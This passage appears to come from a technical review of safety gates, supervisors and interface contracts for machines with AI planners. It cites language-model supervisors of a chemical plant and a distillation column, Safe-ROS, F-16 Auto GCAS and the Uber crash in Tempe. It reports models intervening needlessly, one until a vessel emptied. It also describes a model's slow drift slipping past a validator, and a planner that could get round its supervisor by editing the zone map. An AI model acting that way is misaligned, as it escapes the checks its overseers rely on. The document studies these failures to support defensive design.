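The 39 runs, each lasting up to 48 simulated hours, covered thirteen situations with three patterns of measurement noise each. In five situations the basic controllers needed no help, in five they let the plant trip, and in three they couldn't follow a change of product. A run counted as a success if the plant stayed within all hard limits without a shutdown.

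| Control | Successes out of 39 | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers alone | 24 | none |
| Basic controllers with the engineers' protective functions always on | 39 | none |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

The models clearly did better than the basic controllers, but the plant may not have needed a reasoning model. A simple table of rules, given the same summary and the same actions, also kept the plant within its limits, because switching on the existing protective functions was enough. The best model identified the true cause at least once in all 15 runs that would otherwise have tripped, whereas the rules did so in two. That may help the people who repair the plant, but the study doesn't include a situation in which none of the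 existing protective functions would have worked.

The validator contributed little to these results. Sonnet-5 at high effort succeeded in all 39 runs even after Alhazmi removed the validator. In the original runs with that model, the simulation rejected no proposals and the fixed limits rejected three. These runs are good evidence that the model decided well, but they hardly test the validator. The validator also did not prevent the three trips in the 156 runs with the four model configurations.

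In one of those trips, Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a disturbance in the raw materials for a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 identified the problem correctly but then abandoned that diagnosis. In the third, GLM-5.2 intervened in a situation that would have corrected itself, and continued until a vessel ran empty. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no action, and only this run ended badly.

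An alarm alone is therefore a poor reason to give a model authority. A stricter gate could call the model only when a simulation predicts that the plant will break a limit if nobody acts. This gate would miss some real emergencies, because the simulator has no information about what is disturbing the plant. The perfect scores also come from a small sample. If the 39 runs were independent, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 7% at 95% confidence. If they are counted as only thirteen independent situations, the upper limit is 21%.

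### Where a language model helped a distillation column and where it did harm

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows that an AI supervisor can be useful in some states of ordinary operation and harmful in others. Every five minutes, a language model proposed target purities for the products at the top and bottom of a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling. A conventional predictive controller then adjusted the flows to reach those targets. Rosenthal compared this arrangement at sixteen operating points with the same controller using fixed targets.

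The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, helped when the column had to reach its target from an unfamiliar starting point. The deviation from the target, added up over time and taken at the 95th percentile to describe the bad runs, was 0.35 times that of the conventional controller. The language model did worse at the routine task for which engineers had designed the conventional controller, which was to keep a column already on target there during a disturbance. In that task, the deviation was 10 times that of the conventional controller, and the confidence interval reached 16 times.

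The harm is better established than the benefit. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than the controller against disturbances, though only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. In the task where the first model had helped, 767 of the second model's 800 runs broke down before the end, as did about 416 of the first model's. We can therefore infer little from the first model's favourable ratio about how reliably it finishes the task.

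Rosenthal also tested a gate that checks every proposal:

1. It copies the current state of the simulated column.
2. It runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets.
3. It checks the result against nine constraints on product purity, liquid levels, physically possible flows and compositions, and the range of the actuators.
4. If the copy breaks a constraint, the gate blocks the proposal and uses the last target that it accepted.

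The gate handled 1,839 proposals at four operating points and blocked 590. In 318 of those cases, it replaced a harmful or wrong target with the specified one. In another 221, the proposal was already the specified target, and the gate replaced it with the same target. The remaining 51 blocks ended the run because the gate rejected the first proposal and had no earlier target to use instead.

The specified purity at the top and the safety limit were both 0.99. The conventional controller settled above this value by less than 0.001, so the simulated copy broke the limit even when nobody had proposed anything unusual. This caused 534 of the 590 blocks and made one operating point unusable in all 50 runs. Rosenthal's first remedy is to set the target a little inside the limit. The tug would have the same problem if its normal distance from other vehicles were exactly 5.4 m. The gate also needs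 a safe action to use before it has accepted anything, which for the tug is standing still.

The gate did not catch a slow drift. In six of ten runs at one operating point, the model treated the disturbed state of the column as a new specification and repeatedly moved its target a little to follow it. The gate accepted each move because it looked safe for the next 30 minutes. When the drift reached a limit, the gate blocked further moves, which reduced the 95th-percentile deviation from 11.5 to 0.8. But it then held the last accepted target, which had already drifted, and none of the runs examined returned to the original specification within the hour. Adding one sentence to the model's instructions reduced the number of runs with this drift from six to zero.

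GLM-5.2's two trips in the chemical plant arose in the same way, from sequences of individually acceptable actions. A gate can guard against this by also limiting the target's total movement away from the operator's original target, and by using that original target as the substitute if it also passes the check.

### Choosing between the policies

Both simulations are evidence against a general rule that AI should not act in abnormal states. But a chemical plant differs from a tug in ways that matter for the gate. The plant's model had three minutes to act, whereas the tug has 0.3 s. Stopping nearly always makes the tug safe, but stopping a plant is expensive and can be dangerous. The quality of the conventional controller also matters, since the language model helped the column only where that controller was weak.

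Designers can therefore ask, for each state, what would control the machine if the AI component did not. Where a verified fallback works well, as braking does for the tug, the AI component has little to add and should have no authority. The AI component may be worth calling where the alternatives are poor and there is time to check its proposal. Rosenthal suggests dividing control of the column this way, with the conventional controller as the default and the language model used only to reach new targets, but has not tested this.

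The tug can use both policies in turn. The gate excludes the planner while the tug brakes for a pallet. Once the tug has stopped, there is more time, so the planner could propose a slow route around the pallet for a remote operator to approve.

### Advice and confirmation

An AI component with no access to the actuators can't send them a dangerous command, so many teams start by withholding that access. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned assistant for the operators of a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The detector provides the timing and trigger signals for the ALICE experiment, which can't record data without it. In the first stage, the assistant may read measurements, past alarms and manuals and suggest what is wrong, but it can't execute anything.

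In a later stage, the assistant could offer "Quick Commands", which are expert-approved procedures with fixed bounds, such as resetting a certain group of circuit boards. The assistant would explain the proposal and list its operations, and an operator with the right permissions would have to confirm it. The control software would then check the command against the state of the detector and block it if, for example, it conflicted with another alarm.

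That last check is valuable because the state can change while the operator reads the proposal. It also catches some mistakes by operators who confirm out of habit. The design is still a proposal without results. Mermer and colleagues intend to record how often suggestions are correct, how long operators take to find a fault, and how much they trust the assistant. It would also be useful to include some deliberately wrong suggestions in training and count how many the operators accept.

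For safety-related systems, the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by how it is used. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes six usage levels. At level A1, the AI is part of a safety system and makes decisions automatically. At level D, it is not part of the safety function and can't affect it, because designers have separated the two. The ISO/IEC report also sorts AI into three technology classes, depending on whether existing safety standards can be applied to it fully, partly or not at all. At level D, established measures are sufficient even for AI that those standards can't cover.

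Flehmig and colleagues place their own system, meant for ships taking on compressed hydrogen, at level D. If hydrogen leaks into a closed compartment, the AI estimates the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of readings and then forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, regardless of the forecast.

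The gas becomes flammable at a concentration of 4% in air. The forecasts were off by 1.8 percentage points on average, so the gas could still become flammable when the forecast is 3%. The system also outputs its uncertainty, which operators will need in such cases. The data came from 32 experiments and simulations of a 5.8 m channel, and the gas may behave differently in a ship's compartment.

The separation is also incomplete, despite the label. The forecast and the shutdown use the same sensors, so a sensor fault can affect both. An operator who sees a reassuring forecast may also wait longer before stopping the transfer by hand. The automatic shutdown still works in that case, but the operator has lost some of the time available to act first.

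For the tug's planner, level D would require evidence that no proposal can bypass or delay the supervisor. The confidence estimator needs the same scrutiny. It stays outside the safety function as long as it only takes authority away from the planner and the supervisor protects people without relying on it. If the team relied on the estimator to prevent collisions, a learned component would be making safety decisions automatically, which is level A1.

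### Handing over at the hardest moment

A gate like the tug's removes the AI component just when the situation becomes difficult and whoever takes over has the least time to respond. As Alhazmi recounts, Bainbridge raised this objection four decades ago, observing that automation takes over the tasks designers can specify and leaves the operator responsible for the abnormal conditions they can't.

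The objection is much weaker if the fallback is automatic. The fallback can brake without understanding the scene, and the safe set contains only states from which braking still works, so it can stop even when continuing to drive would be hard. Driverless metro lines rely on this, because a train can stop safely without a driver. The argument fails when the system's representation of the state omits the danger, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

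The objection is much stronger if a person has to take over. At top speed, the tug crosses its middle band, from 7.4 to 5.4 m, in half a second. If a remote operator needed five seconds to understand the scene, the tug would travel 20 m in that time. Any warning from the gate at these distances would come too late, so the operator can't be the tug's fallback while it is moving. There is more time in the chemical plant. In one of the situations, the first alarm that led to a call came 2.9 hours into the run, and without help the plant tripped after about six hours, so a person could have taken over without hurry.

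The machine's condition at the handover also matters. An operator taking over when the gate blocked the distillation column's drifting target would have found a column that had been moving away from its specification for several cycles. The gate should therefore report gradual changes well before they reach a limit and display the original target beside the current one. In all three runs of one situation in the chemical plant, Sonnet-5 left a product 13.6 percentage points off its target. The model corrected this every time when the summary also stated the difference between target and result. A person taking over in a hurry could also overlook such a deviation.

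Some designers would answer the objection by leaving the AI component in charge, with limits, as in Alhazmi's study. That avoids the handover, but the study compared the models only with other controllers, so it can't show whether the AI or a human operator would manage an emergency better. Where a person has to decide, the gate can send the request before the difficulty begins. If the tug may need approval to pass a parked pallet in an aisle, it can contact the remote operator before entering and wait at the entrance if no answer comes.

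## Writing down what each part assumes and guarantees

The tug's gate withdraws the planner's authority 5.4 m from an obstacle because the brakes are supposed to stop the tug within that distance. The people who programmed the gate didn't build the brakes, and the brake supplier may not know that the gate exists. An interface contract states in writing what a component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Engineers can write one for every part and compare them before connecting the parts.

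### What goes into a contract

The first entry records which estimate of the machine's state the part uses and the largest error in that estimate the part can tolerate. Two parts that both use "the position" may take it from different sources. If the zone map uses the localisation software and the supervisor uses the wheel sensors, they can place the tug in different zones.

Units and reference frames also belong in the contract. Suppose the tug's scanner sits 0.4 m behind the front bumper. If the scanner team measures distances from the scanner but the supervisor team reads them as distances from the bumper, the tug brakes 0.4 m too late and can hit an obstacle at 1.3 m/s.

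Engineers specify timing as the worst-case delay, since an average hides the slow cases, and define the events that start and end the delay. Every measurement should carry the time the sensor took it, not just the time it arrived, because a scan may have waited in a queue.

In the remaining entries, engineers list every actuator the part commands, so that they notice when two parts command the same brake. They specify what the part does when an input is missing, late or implausible. They also list which commands the part may block and which it must never block, such as a worker's manual release of the brakes.

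### A contract for the tug's supervisor and brake

| Entry | Supervisor | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| State estimate | speed, and position with an error of up to 0.2 m | none |
| Units and frame | metres and m/s, with distances from the front bumper | m/s², for the tug together with its carts |
| Timing | sends the command within 0.15 s of an obstacle appearing | reaches full force within 0.15 s of receiving the command |
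| Actuators | motors, steering and brake | brake |
| Missing input | brakes if a scan doesn't arrive on time | closes if no message arrives in a cycle |
| May block | any command from the planner, but never the manual brake release | the drive motors while the brake is closed |
| Assumes | the brake meets its guarantee | a dry floor and a load no heavier than in the brake tests |
| Guarantees | the tug stops before any stationary obstacle that the scanner detects | at least 2 m/s² |

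The two delays of 0.15 s add up to the tug's 0.3 s. The supervisor's 0.15 s delay consists of up to 0.1 s until the next decision and 0.05 s to process the scan and send the command.

Now suppose the brake supplier guarantees a response time of 0.3 s, measured from receiving the command to reaching full force. The supervisor team's documents also list 0.3 s, but that figure starts when the obstacle appears. The actual time from the obstacle appearing to full braking force is 0.45 s. At top speed, the extra 0.15 s adds 0.6 m of travel, so the tug needs 6.0 m to stop and can hit the obstacle at 1.5 m/s.

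The team can buy a faster brake or put the longer delay into the stopping-distance formula. The second option changes every number calculated from it. The gate's limit rises from 5.4 to 6.0 m, and the speed limit at the crossing with 3 m of clear view falls from 2.8 to 2.5 m/s. Lowering the top speed to 3.7 m/s would let the tug stop within the gate's old limit, but the supervisor, still using the old delay, would start braking at 4.7 m when the tug needed 5.3 m.

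The entry for missing inputs shows a mistake in the gate's example conditions, which exclude the planner only after two cycles without a scan. An obstacle may appear just after the last good scan, and waiting for a second cycle adds 0.1 s that the 0.3 s doesn't cover. Therefore, either the supervisor has to brake after the first missing scan or the team has to add 0.4 m to the stopping distance at top speed.

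### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Each contract has the form "if assumption *A*<sub>i</sub> holds, part *i* provides guarantee *G*<sub>i</sub>". Let *E* stand for the conditions that the environment must meet. To show that the combination is safe, engineers have to establish that

- every *A*<sub>i</sub> follows from *E* and the guarantees of the other parts,
- *E* and all the guarantees together imply the safety requirement for the whole machine, and
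- no guarantee depends on itself, either directly or through other parts.

An assumption is discharged when another part's guarantee or a condition in *E* implies it. The localisation team's guarantee discharges the supervisor's assumption about position error, and the gate discharges the brake's assumption about the load by preventing the planner from driving with a heavier load. No component can guarantee a dry floor, so that assumption belongs in *E*, and the warehouse operator has to keep the floor dry or mark a wet zone with a lower speed limit.

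If contracts depend on each other in a circle, they can look complete without proving that any of their guarantees hold. Suppose the localisation software keeps its error below 0.2 m only if the tug drives no faster than 4 m/s, because scans become distorted at higher speeds. The supervisor enforces that speed limit, but gets its speed reading from the localisation software. If the reading is too low, the supervisor can let the tug exceed 4 m/s, which makes the localisation worse. Both contracts are still true, because each promises its guarantee only if the other guarantee holds, and both guarantees have failed.

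An independent speed sensor on a wheel removes the circular dependency. Engineers can also remove it by arguing one cycle at a time. If the tug starts at a standstill with a correct position, and each cycle's guarantees depend only on those of earlier cycles, the guarantees carry over from one cycle to the next. The supervisor then has to leave enough margin that the tug can't exceed 4 m/s before the next estimate arrives.

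Two parts can depend on each other without their guarantees being circular. The brake needs a message from the supervisor in every cycle, and the supervisor needs the brake to stop the tug, but the supervisor can send its messages whether or not the brake works. Engineers therefore have to trace the dependencies between individual guarantees, because a diagram of the parts alone would show a loop.

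For a machine built by several teams, the whole procedure is as follows:

1. List the parts and everything that passes between them, including power, manual controls and maintenance connections.
2. Write each part's contract with its measured worst-case values.
3. Next to each assumption, write the guarantee that discharges it. Compare the numbers, the units, the test conditions, and the start and end of every time interval.
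4. Assign each assumption about the environment to a named person, and monitor it during operation where possible.
5. Trace what each guarantee depends on and break any circles.
6. Derive the safety requirement for the whole machine from the guarantees. For the tug, this means recalculating the stopping distance.
7. Measure the critical values again on the assembled machine, such as the delay from the scanner to the wheels.

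If an assumption has no matching guarantee, the team must change a part or restrict what the machine does.

### Keeping every command behind the supervisor

The supervisor cannot guarantee anything about commands it never receives. Engineers therefore require every command to an actuator to pass through the supervisor.

Separate processors enforce this rule most directly. If only the supervisor's processor is wired to the motors and brakes, a fault in the planner's software can't bypass the supervisor. On a shared chip, a hypervisor can give one partition sole access to the actuators, as on the rover that Nesti and colleagues built. Teams can also use middleware, the software that passes messages between programs, and set the motors to accept commands only from the supervisor's channel. This is the weakest option unless the middleware restricts which programs may write to that channel, because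 another program could send commands there by mistake.

Some bypasses don't look like command paths. A maintenance laptop may control the motors directly, or a motor controller may repeat its last speed command when messages stop. The planner could also bypass the supervisor by editing the zone map that the supervisor uses. If a theorem about the remaining risk assumes no bypass, engineers need to close all these routes before they rely on it.

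Sometimes a supervisor has to work through a component that its designers can't change. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, describes a NASA drone with a commercial autopilot. Independent safety software monitors the flight and can command the autopilot to hold its position or land. Before sending a command, the software checks whether the autopilot can carry it out in its current state. This check catches some failures, but the autopilot still flies the drone, so the contract should state that the protection depends on the autopilot carrying out the command. Neogi and colleagues also require the monitor to be independent of the system it observes and to have stronger evidence of correctness.

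### What Safe-ROS proved about an inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied formal verification to the protective software of a four-wheeled robot designed to inspect nuclear sites. The robot uses ROS, a common robotics middleware. An unverified navigation program proposes speeds. A safety program reads the laser scans and sends a stop signal when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A third program, the interceptor, passes the proposed speeds to the wheels or replaces them with zero.

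The team verified the safety program with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. The check proved that whenever the program has recorded "too close", it eventually records "stopped". The proof gives no deadline, because the model checker can't handle explicit times. It also doesn't show that the wheels have stopped, because the program records "stopped" immediately after sending the signal to stop.

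For the interceptor, Benjumea and colleagues wrote a contract in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof tools:

- if there is a stop request, the output is zero speed;
- if there is no stop request, the output equals the proposed speed.

Dafny proved both statements automatically. The proof applies to a model of the interceptor, but the robot runs a Python version that differs from the model in at least one way. According to the paper, the robot resumes normal driving when no new stop signals arrive, whereas in the model a stop request lasts until another message cancels it.

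The rule for resuming also allows driving whenever there are no stop signals. If the safety program crashes, it sends none, and the interceptor forwards all commands from the navigation program. The tug's brake, by contrast, closes when messages stop.

Benjumea and colleagues state that their proofs don't cover perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators, and that they did not verify ROS or the operating system. The safety and navigation programs share a laser scanner and computing hardware, although the architecture is meant to keep them separate. The team has not shown how the safety of the whole robot follows from the interaction of its parts, and it notes that a robot may stop in a hazardous place.

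The team also tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory, where they moved cones and barrels while it was driving. It stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials. A guarantee that the robot will "eventually" stop sets no deadline, so it can't discharge an assumption about stopping distance. This matters when the distance is only 5 cm. With the tug's brakes and 0.3 s delay, a robot could stop within 5 cm only from below 0.15 m/s, even with no position error.

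### Auto GCAS on the F-16

Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, is a good example of careful integration. Its developers turned each of their three ranked priorities into specific requirements. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a presentation by Skoog, the project's manager at NASA, explains the first, "do no harm". The system may manoeuvre only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.

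To meet that condition, the developers combined the interlocks for refuelling, landing and low speed with failure checks. Monitors report faults in the supporting subsystems, and the recovery stays blocked until those faults clear. The system checks the integrity of its data when it decides a recovery is necessary and again when it performs the recovery. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the system inhibits itself if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude. It also alerts the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery, so the pilot knows the protection is unavailable.

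Auto GCAS thus does nothing when it lacks reliable data, whereas the tug brakes. Both choices make sense. The F-16 normally has a pilot who can keep flying, and a wrong manoeuvre near the ground could be fatal. The tug has nobody on board, and stopping is nearly always safe.

To apply the second priority, "do not interfere", the developers had to define interference numerically. They used the time available, which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. Skoog prefers time to distance because time accounts for the dive angle, the speed and the aircraft's performance. The 1.5-second limit from the 1995 pilot study refers to this time. After each run in that study, the pilots also rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the recovery was.

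Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a team member as putting the limit at about 1.5 s "from impact". The wording may be loose, but taken literally it describes a different quantity, because the aircraft would hit the ground some time after the last chance to recover. An engineer who combined one definition with the number meant for the other would make the same kind of mistake as the tug's brake supplier.

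The later flight tests approached the limit in steps, starting with at least 4 s available and going down to 3, 2 and 1.5 s, or stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. The team simulated every run first. One objective was to measure how much the navigation system, the terrain data and the autopilot each contributed to the total error. Engineers need this information to check one supplier's guarantee against another team's assumption. Few projects could copy this effort in full, since by Skoog's count, earlier development over 22 years had included more than 2,500 automatic recoveries and more than 40 evaluation pilots.

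Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch was important for the pilots' trust. But an earlier test team came to doubt that pilots should be able to override a recovery. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR quotes Skoog as saying that even a slight override in the wrong direction sent the aircraft below its minimum altitude. The requirements Hobbs and colleagues list still allow the pilot to interrupt, which is easier to justify when a recovery starts so late that pilots rarely want to.

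An off switch lets a person deliberately bypass the supervisor. On the F-16, a trained pilot is still in control after using it. On the tug, the same switch would leave the unverified planner in control, so it should also disconnect the planner and allow only manual driving at walking speed.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

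Volvo and Uber told investigators that they considered their systems incompatible for two reasons. The two radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret signals, and the car's brake module could not assign priority if both systems commanded braking. An interface contract should reveal conflicts like these. Here the companies knew about them and responded by switching off Volvo's protection. The NTSB found that Uber did not replace the full capabilities of Volvo's system, and that this removed a layer of safety and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

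Uber's system detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but did not brake for her:

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | the radar detected her and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 45 mph | the classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | the system saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
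| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | steering around her was no longer possible, and the system began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | the suppression ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | the operator took the steering wheel |

Whenever the pedestrian's classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

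The one-second suppression was a deliberate feature called "action suppression". Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, so the system withheld braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. After the second had passed, the system was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

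Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. The brakes therefore needed 1.4 s to reach the permitted maximum, but only 1.2 s remained before impact. The car could have braked harder, at about 9 m/s² on that road. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was roughly 22 m from the point of impact. If it had braked at full capacity after the same 0.3 s delay as the tug, it would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of 39.

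Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

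A contract for Uber's system would have listed an attentive operator as an assumption, but nothing guaranteed it. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, the operator looked towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. An inward-facing camera recorded this, but managers only spot-checked such videos. If a monitor had detected that the assumption no longer held, the car could have stopped long before it reached the pedestrian.

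Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, with twenty variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the operator 2.5 s before the original impact, 2.3 s earlier than Uber's alert, and started braking 1.4 s before the impact. Even if the operator did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases, because slowing down gave her time to cross. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

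These results are probably optimistic. Volvo ran the simulation itself, assumed ideal sensors and had the woman walk in a straight line at constant speed. The NTSB also reports that the system could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster when braking would have begun. According to the NTSB, the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would have left an impact at about 15 mph, still far less dangerous than one at 39 mph.

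After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake at the permitted maximum even when braking can't prevent a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made that estimate itself, for a crash it had already studied. It also made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, so the companies could have found a way to use both systems.

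## Resolving conflicts between protective mechanisms

The companies behind the test car in Tempe avoided a conflict between its two automatic braking systems by switching one off. Designers who want to keep both protections need a rule for arbitrating between them, and need to know which states make it impossible to satisfy both.

### Two protections without a common safe action

The tug's front protection brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 5.4 m to stop from top speed. Suppose another team adds a rear protection, because forklifts sometimes follow the tug closely and could run into it when it brakes hard. The team assumes that a forklift driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². With a forklift 1 m behind at the same speed, the rear protection therefore limits the tug's braking to 1 m/s².

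At 1 m/s², the tug must allow 9.4 m to stop: 1.2 m for delay, 8 m for braking and 0.2 m for position error. Suppose a pallet is 7.4 m ahead. Delay and position error leave 6 m for braking, so the tug needs to brake at 4²/(2 × 6) = 1.33 m/s². The brakes can easily deliver that, but the rear protection does not allow it. Braking at 1 m/s² would make the tug hit the pallet at 2 m/s, while braking at 2 m/s² would make the forklift hit the tug at a relative speed of 2 m/s.

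Both teams computed their safe sets correctly. The tug is in the front protection's safe set, because 7.4 m is more than 5.4 m, and in the rear protection's safe set, because gentle braking avoids the forklift. But any command that keeps it in one set takes it out of the other, so the overlap of two safe sets need not be a safe set. This problem arises when each team computes a safe set for its own limit and someone simply intersects the results. Hobbs and colleagues avoid it by looking for one safe set that takes every limit into account.

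Combining safe sets with "or" instead of "and" avoids this problem. *SafeSpace* (2026) uses the fact that a union of control-invariant sets is itself control invariant. Any state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and some permitted control keeps the machine in that set. The tug, for example, is safe as long as either braking or turning into an empty side aisle would still avoid every collision.

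For the tug, engineers can work out the joint boundary by hand:

| Forklift's distance behind the tug | Hardest braking that avoids the forklift | Distance the tug needs ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.0 m/s² | 9.4 m |
| 2 m | 1.33 m/s² | 7.4 m |
| 3 m | 1.6 m/s² | 6.4 m |
| 4 m or more | 2.0 m/s² | 5.4 m |

The supervisor can use this table only if the forklift keeps its distance. A driver who closes the gap from 4 m to 1 m while the tug is 6 m from a pallet pushes the tug out of the joint safe set, without any error by the tug. The warehouse could require forklifts to stay 4 m back, which adds an assumption about the environment to the tug's contracts. Or the tug could always plan for braking at 1 m/s², but with 5.4 m of clear view it could then drive at only 2.9 m/s. If the warehouse accepts neither, the team has to decide in advance which collision is worse.

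### What each arbitration rule does to the tug

With fixed priority, the highest-ranked protection always overrides the others. Its guarantee holds if it also checks every command that lower-ranked protections send while in control. The other guarantees hold only when there is no conflict. The rule is easy to verify because testers can go through the list of ranks, but one order may not suit every situation. Braking for a person ahead should outrank protecting the tug's rear, but braking hard for a pallet of empty boxes could injure the forklift driver behind. If the tug can't distinguish the two, it must treat the obstacle as a person.

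Giving control to the protection against the most urgent threat avoids a fixed priority order. Designers need a common measure of urgency, such as the time left before each protection can no longer succeed. This works when one danger is over before the next becomes critical. On the tug, however, dealing with one danger makes the other more urgent. Suppose the front protection waits until 5.4 m and brakes fully for half a second, and then the rear protection takes over and limits braking to 1 m/s². The forklift hits the tug at 1.4 m/s, and the tug reaches the pallet at 2.1 m/s or more. Latching the first decision would prevent the change of control, but it would give priority to whichever protection acted first. The urgency rule is also hard to verify, since testers have to cover many sequences of takeovers.

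Blending averages the commands. If the constraints are linear in the command and each command satisfies all of them, the average does too. The tug's two commands, 1.33 and 1 m/s², each satisfy only one constraint. Their average, 1.17 m/s², is too gentle to avoid the pallet and too hard to avoid the forklift, so both collisions occur. This failure is easy to miss because a blend looks smooth in ordinary tests.

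Joint optimisation extends the safety filter to several constraints at once. With *u* for the tug's acceleration, the filter looks for the value closest to the planner's proposal that satisfies

*u* ≤ −1.33 and *u* ≥ −1.

If the optimisation has a solution everywhere in the joint safe set, the safety filter can keep every limit. Where it has no solution, it gives no usable command, so the designers must decide beforehand what the machine will do instead. Proving that a solution will always exist can be very hard, even though solving the optimisation is easy.

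The remaining option is to relax the less important requirement. The filter keeps *u* ≤ −1.33 and changes the rear constraint to *u* ≥ −1 − *δ*, with a penalty for *δ*, the size of the violation. The tug then brakes at 1.33 m/s², and the forklift hits it at 1.2 m/s instead of 2 m/s. Verification has to show that the strict constraints are always compatible and how large *δ* can become.

A penalty can also weaken a requirement when there is no conflict. Suppose the aisle ahead is clear but the planner proposes braking at 2 m/s². If the penalty for *δ*² has the same weight as the squared change to the proposal, the filter chooses 1.5 m/s² and the forklift hits the tug, even though the collision was avoidable. Solving the problem in two steps prevents this. The filter first finds the smallest possible violation, then chooses the command closest to the proposal that doesn't exceed that violation.

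The table compares the rules when a pallet is 7.4 m ahead of the tug and a forklift is 1 m behind it. It leaves out the push the tug receives when the forklift hits it.

| Rule | Braking | At the pallet | At the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front protection has priority | 2 m/s² | stops 2 m short | hit at 2 m/s |
| Rear protection has priority | 1 m/s² | hits it at 2 m/s | no contact |
| Most urgent first | 2, then 1 m/s², starting at 5.4 m | hits it at 2.1 m/s | hit at 1.4 m/s |
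| Equal blend | 1.17 m/s² | hits it at 1.4 m/s | hit at 0.8 m/s |
| Joint optimisation | no solution | undefined | undefined |
| Rear requirement relaxed | 1.33 m/s² | just stops | hit at 1.2 m/s |

If avoiding the pallet matters more, relaxing the rear requirement looks best, but it leaves no room for the push, so the team would want slightly harder braking. None of the rules makes the state safe; avoiding both collisions would have required braking earlier, at the joint boundary of 9.4 m.

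### Testing whether several constraints are compatible

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints compatible at a state if one command satisfies them all. To test this, engineers multiply the left side of each constraint, written in the form "expression ≥ 0", by a non-negative weight and add the results, choosing weights that make the command cancel out. The constraints are compatible exactly when no such choice of weights gives a negative sum. The tug's constraints are −1.33 − *u* ≥ 0 and *u* + 1 ≥ 0, where *u* is the command. With both weights set to 1, *u* cancels and the sum is −0.33, so no command can satisfy both constraints.

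That settles a single state. A safety case needs an answer for a whole region, and testing a few points in it can mislead. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give a small example with a state *x* between 0 and 3 and a command between 0 and 10:

| State *x* | Minimum command | Maximum command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |

Both ends of the range pass, but there is no permitted command in the middle.

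Mousavi and colleagues look for conditions under which checking the corners of a region is enough to cover everything inside it. For example, if a single command works at every corner and the constraints curve in the right direction, that command works throughout the region. They apply this to three connected rooms that must stay between 25 and 30 °C. A calculation done in advance shows that opening every heater valve to 78% satisfies all six limits. In simulations from ten random starting points, this constant setting always kept the temperatures within the permitted range, while an ordinary controller eventually let them leave it every time.

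Another condition covers regions with no such common command. In a second example, one state requires a command between −1 and −0.9 and another requires one between 0.9 and 1. If the command has the same effect on the constraints in every state, engineers can store a safe command for each corner and mix these commands in the same proportions as the corner states. The mixed command is safe because each stored command satisfies all the constraints at its corner. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the constraints may still be compatible if they all fail.

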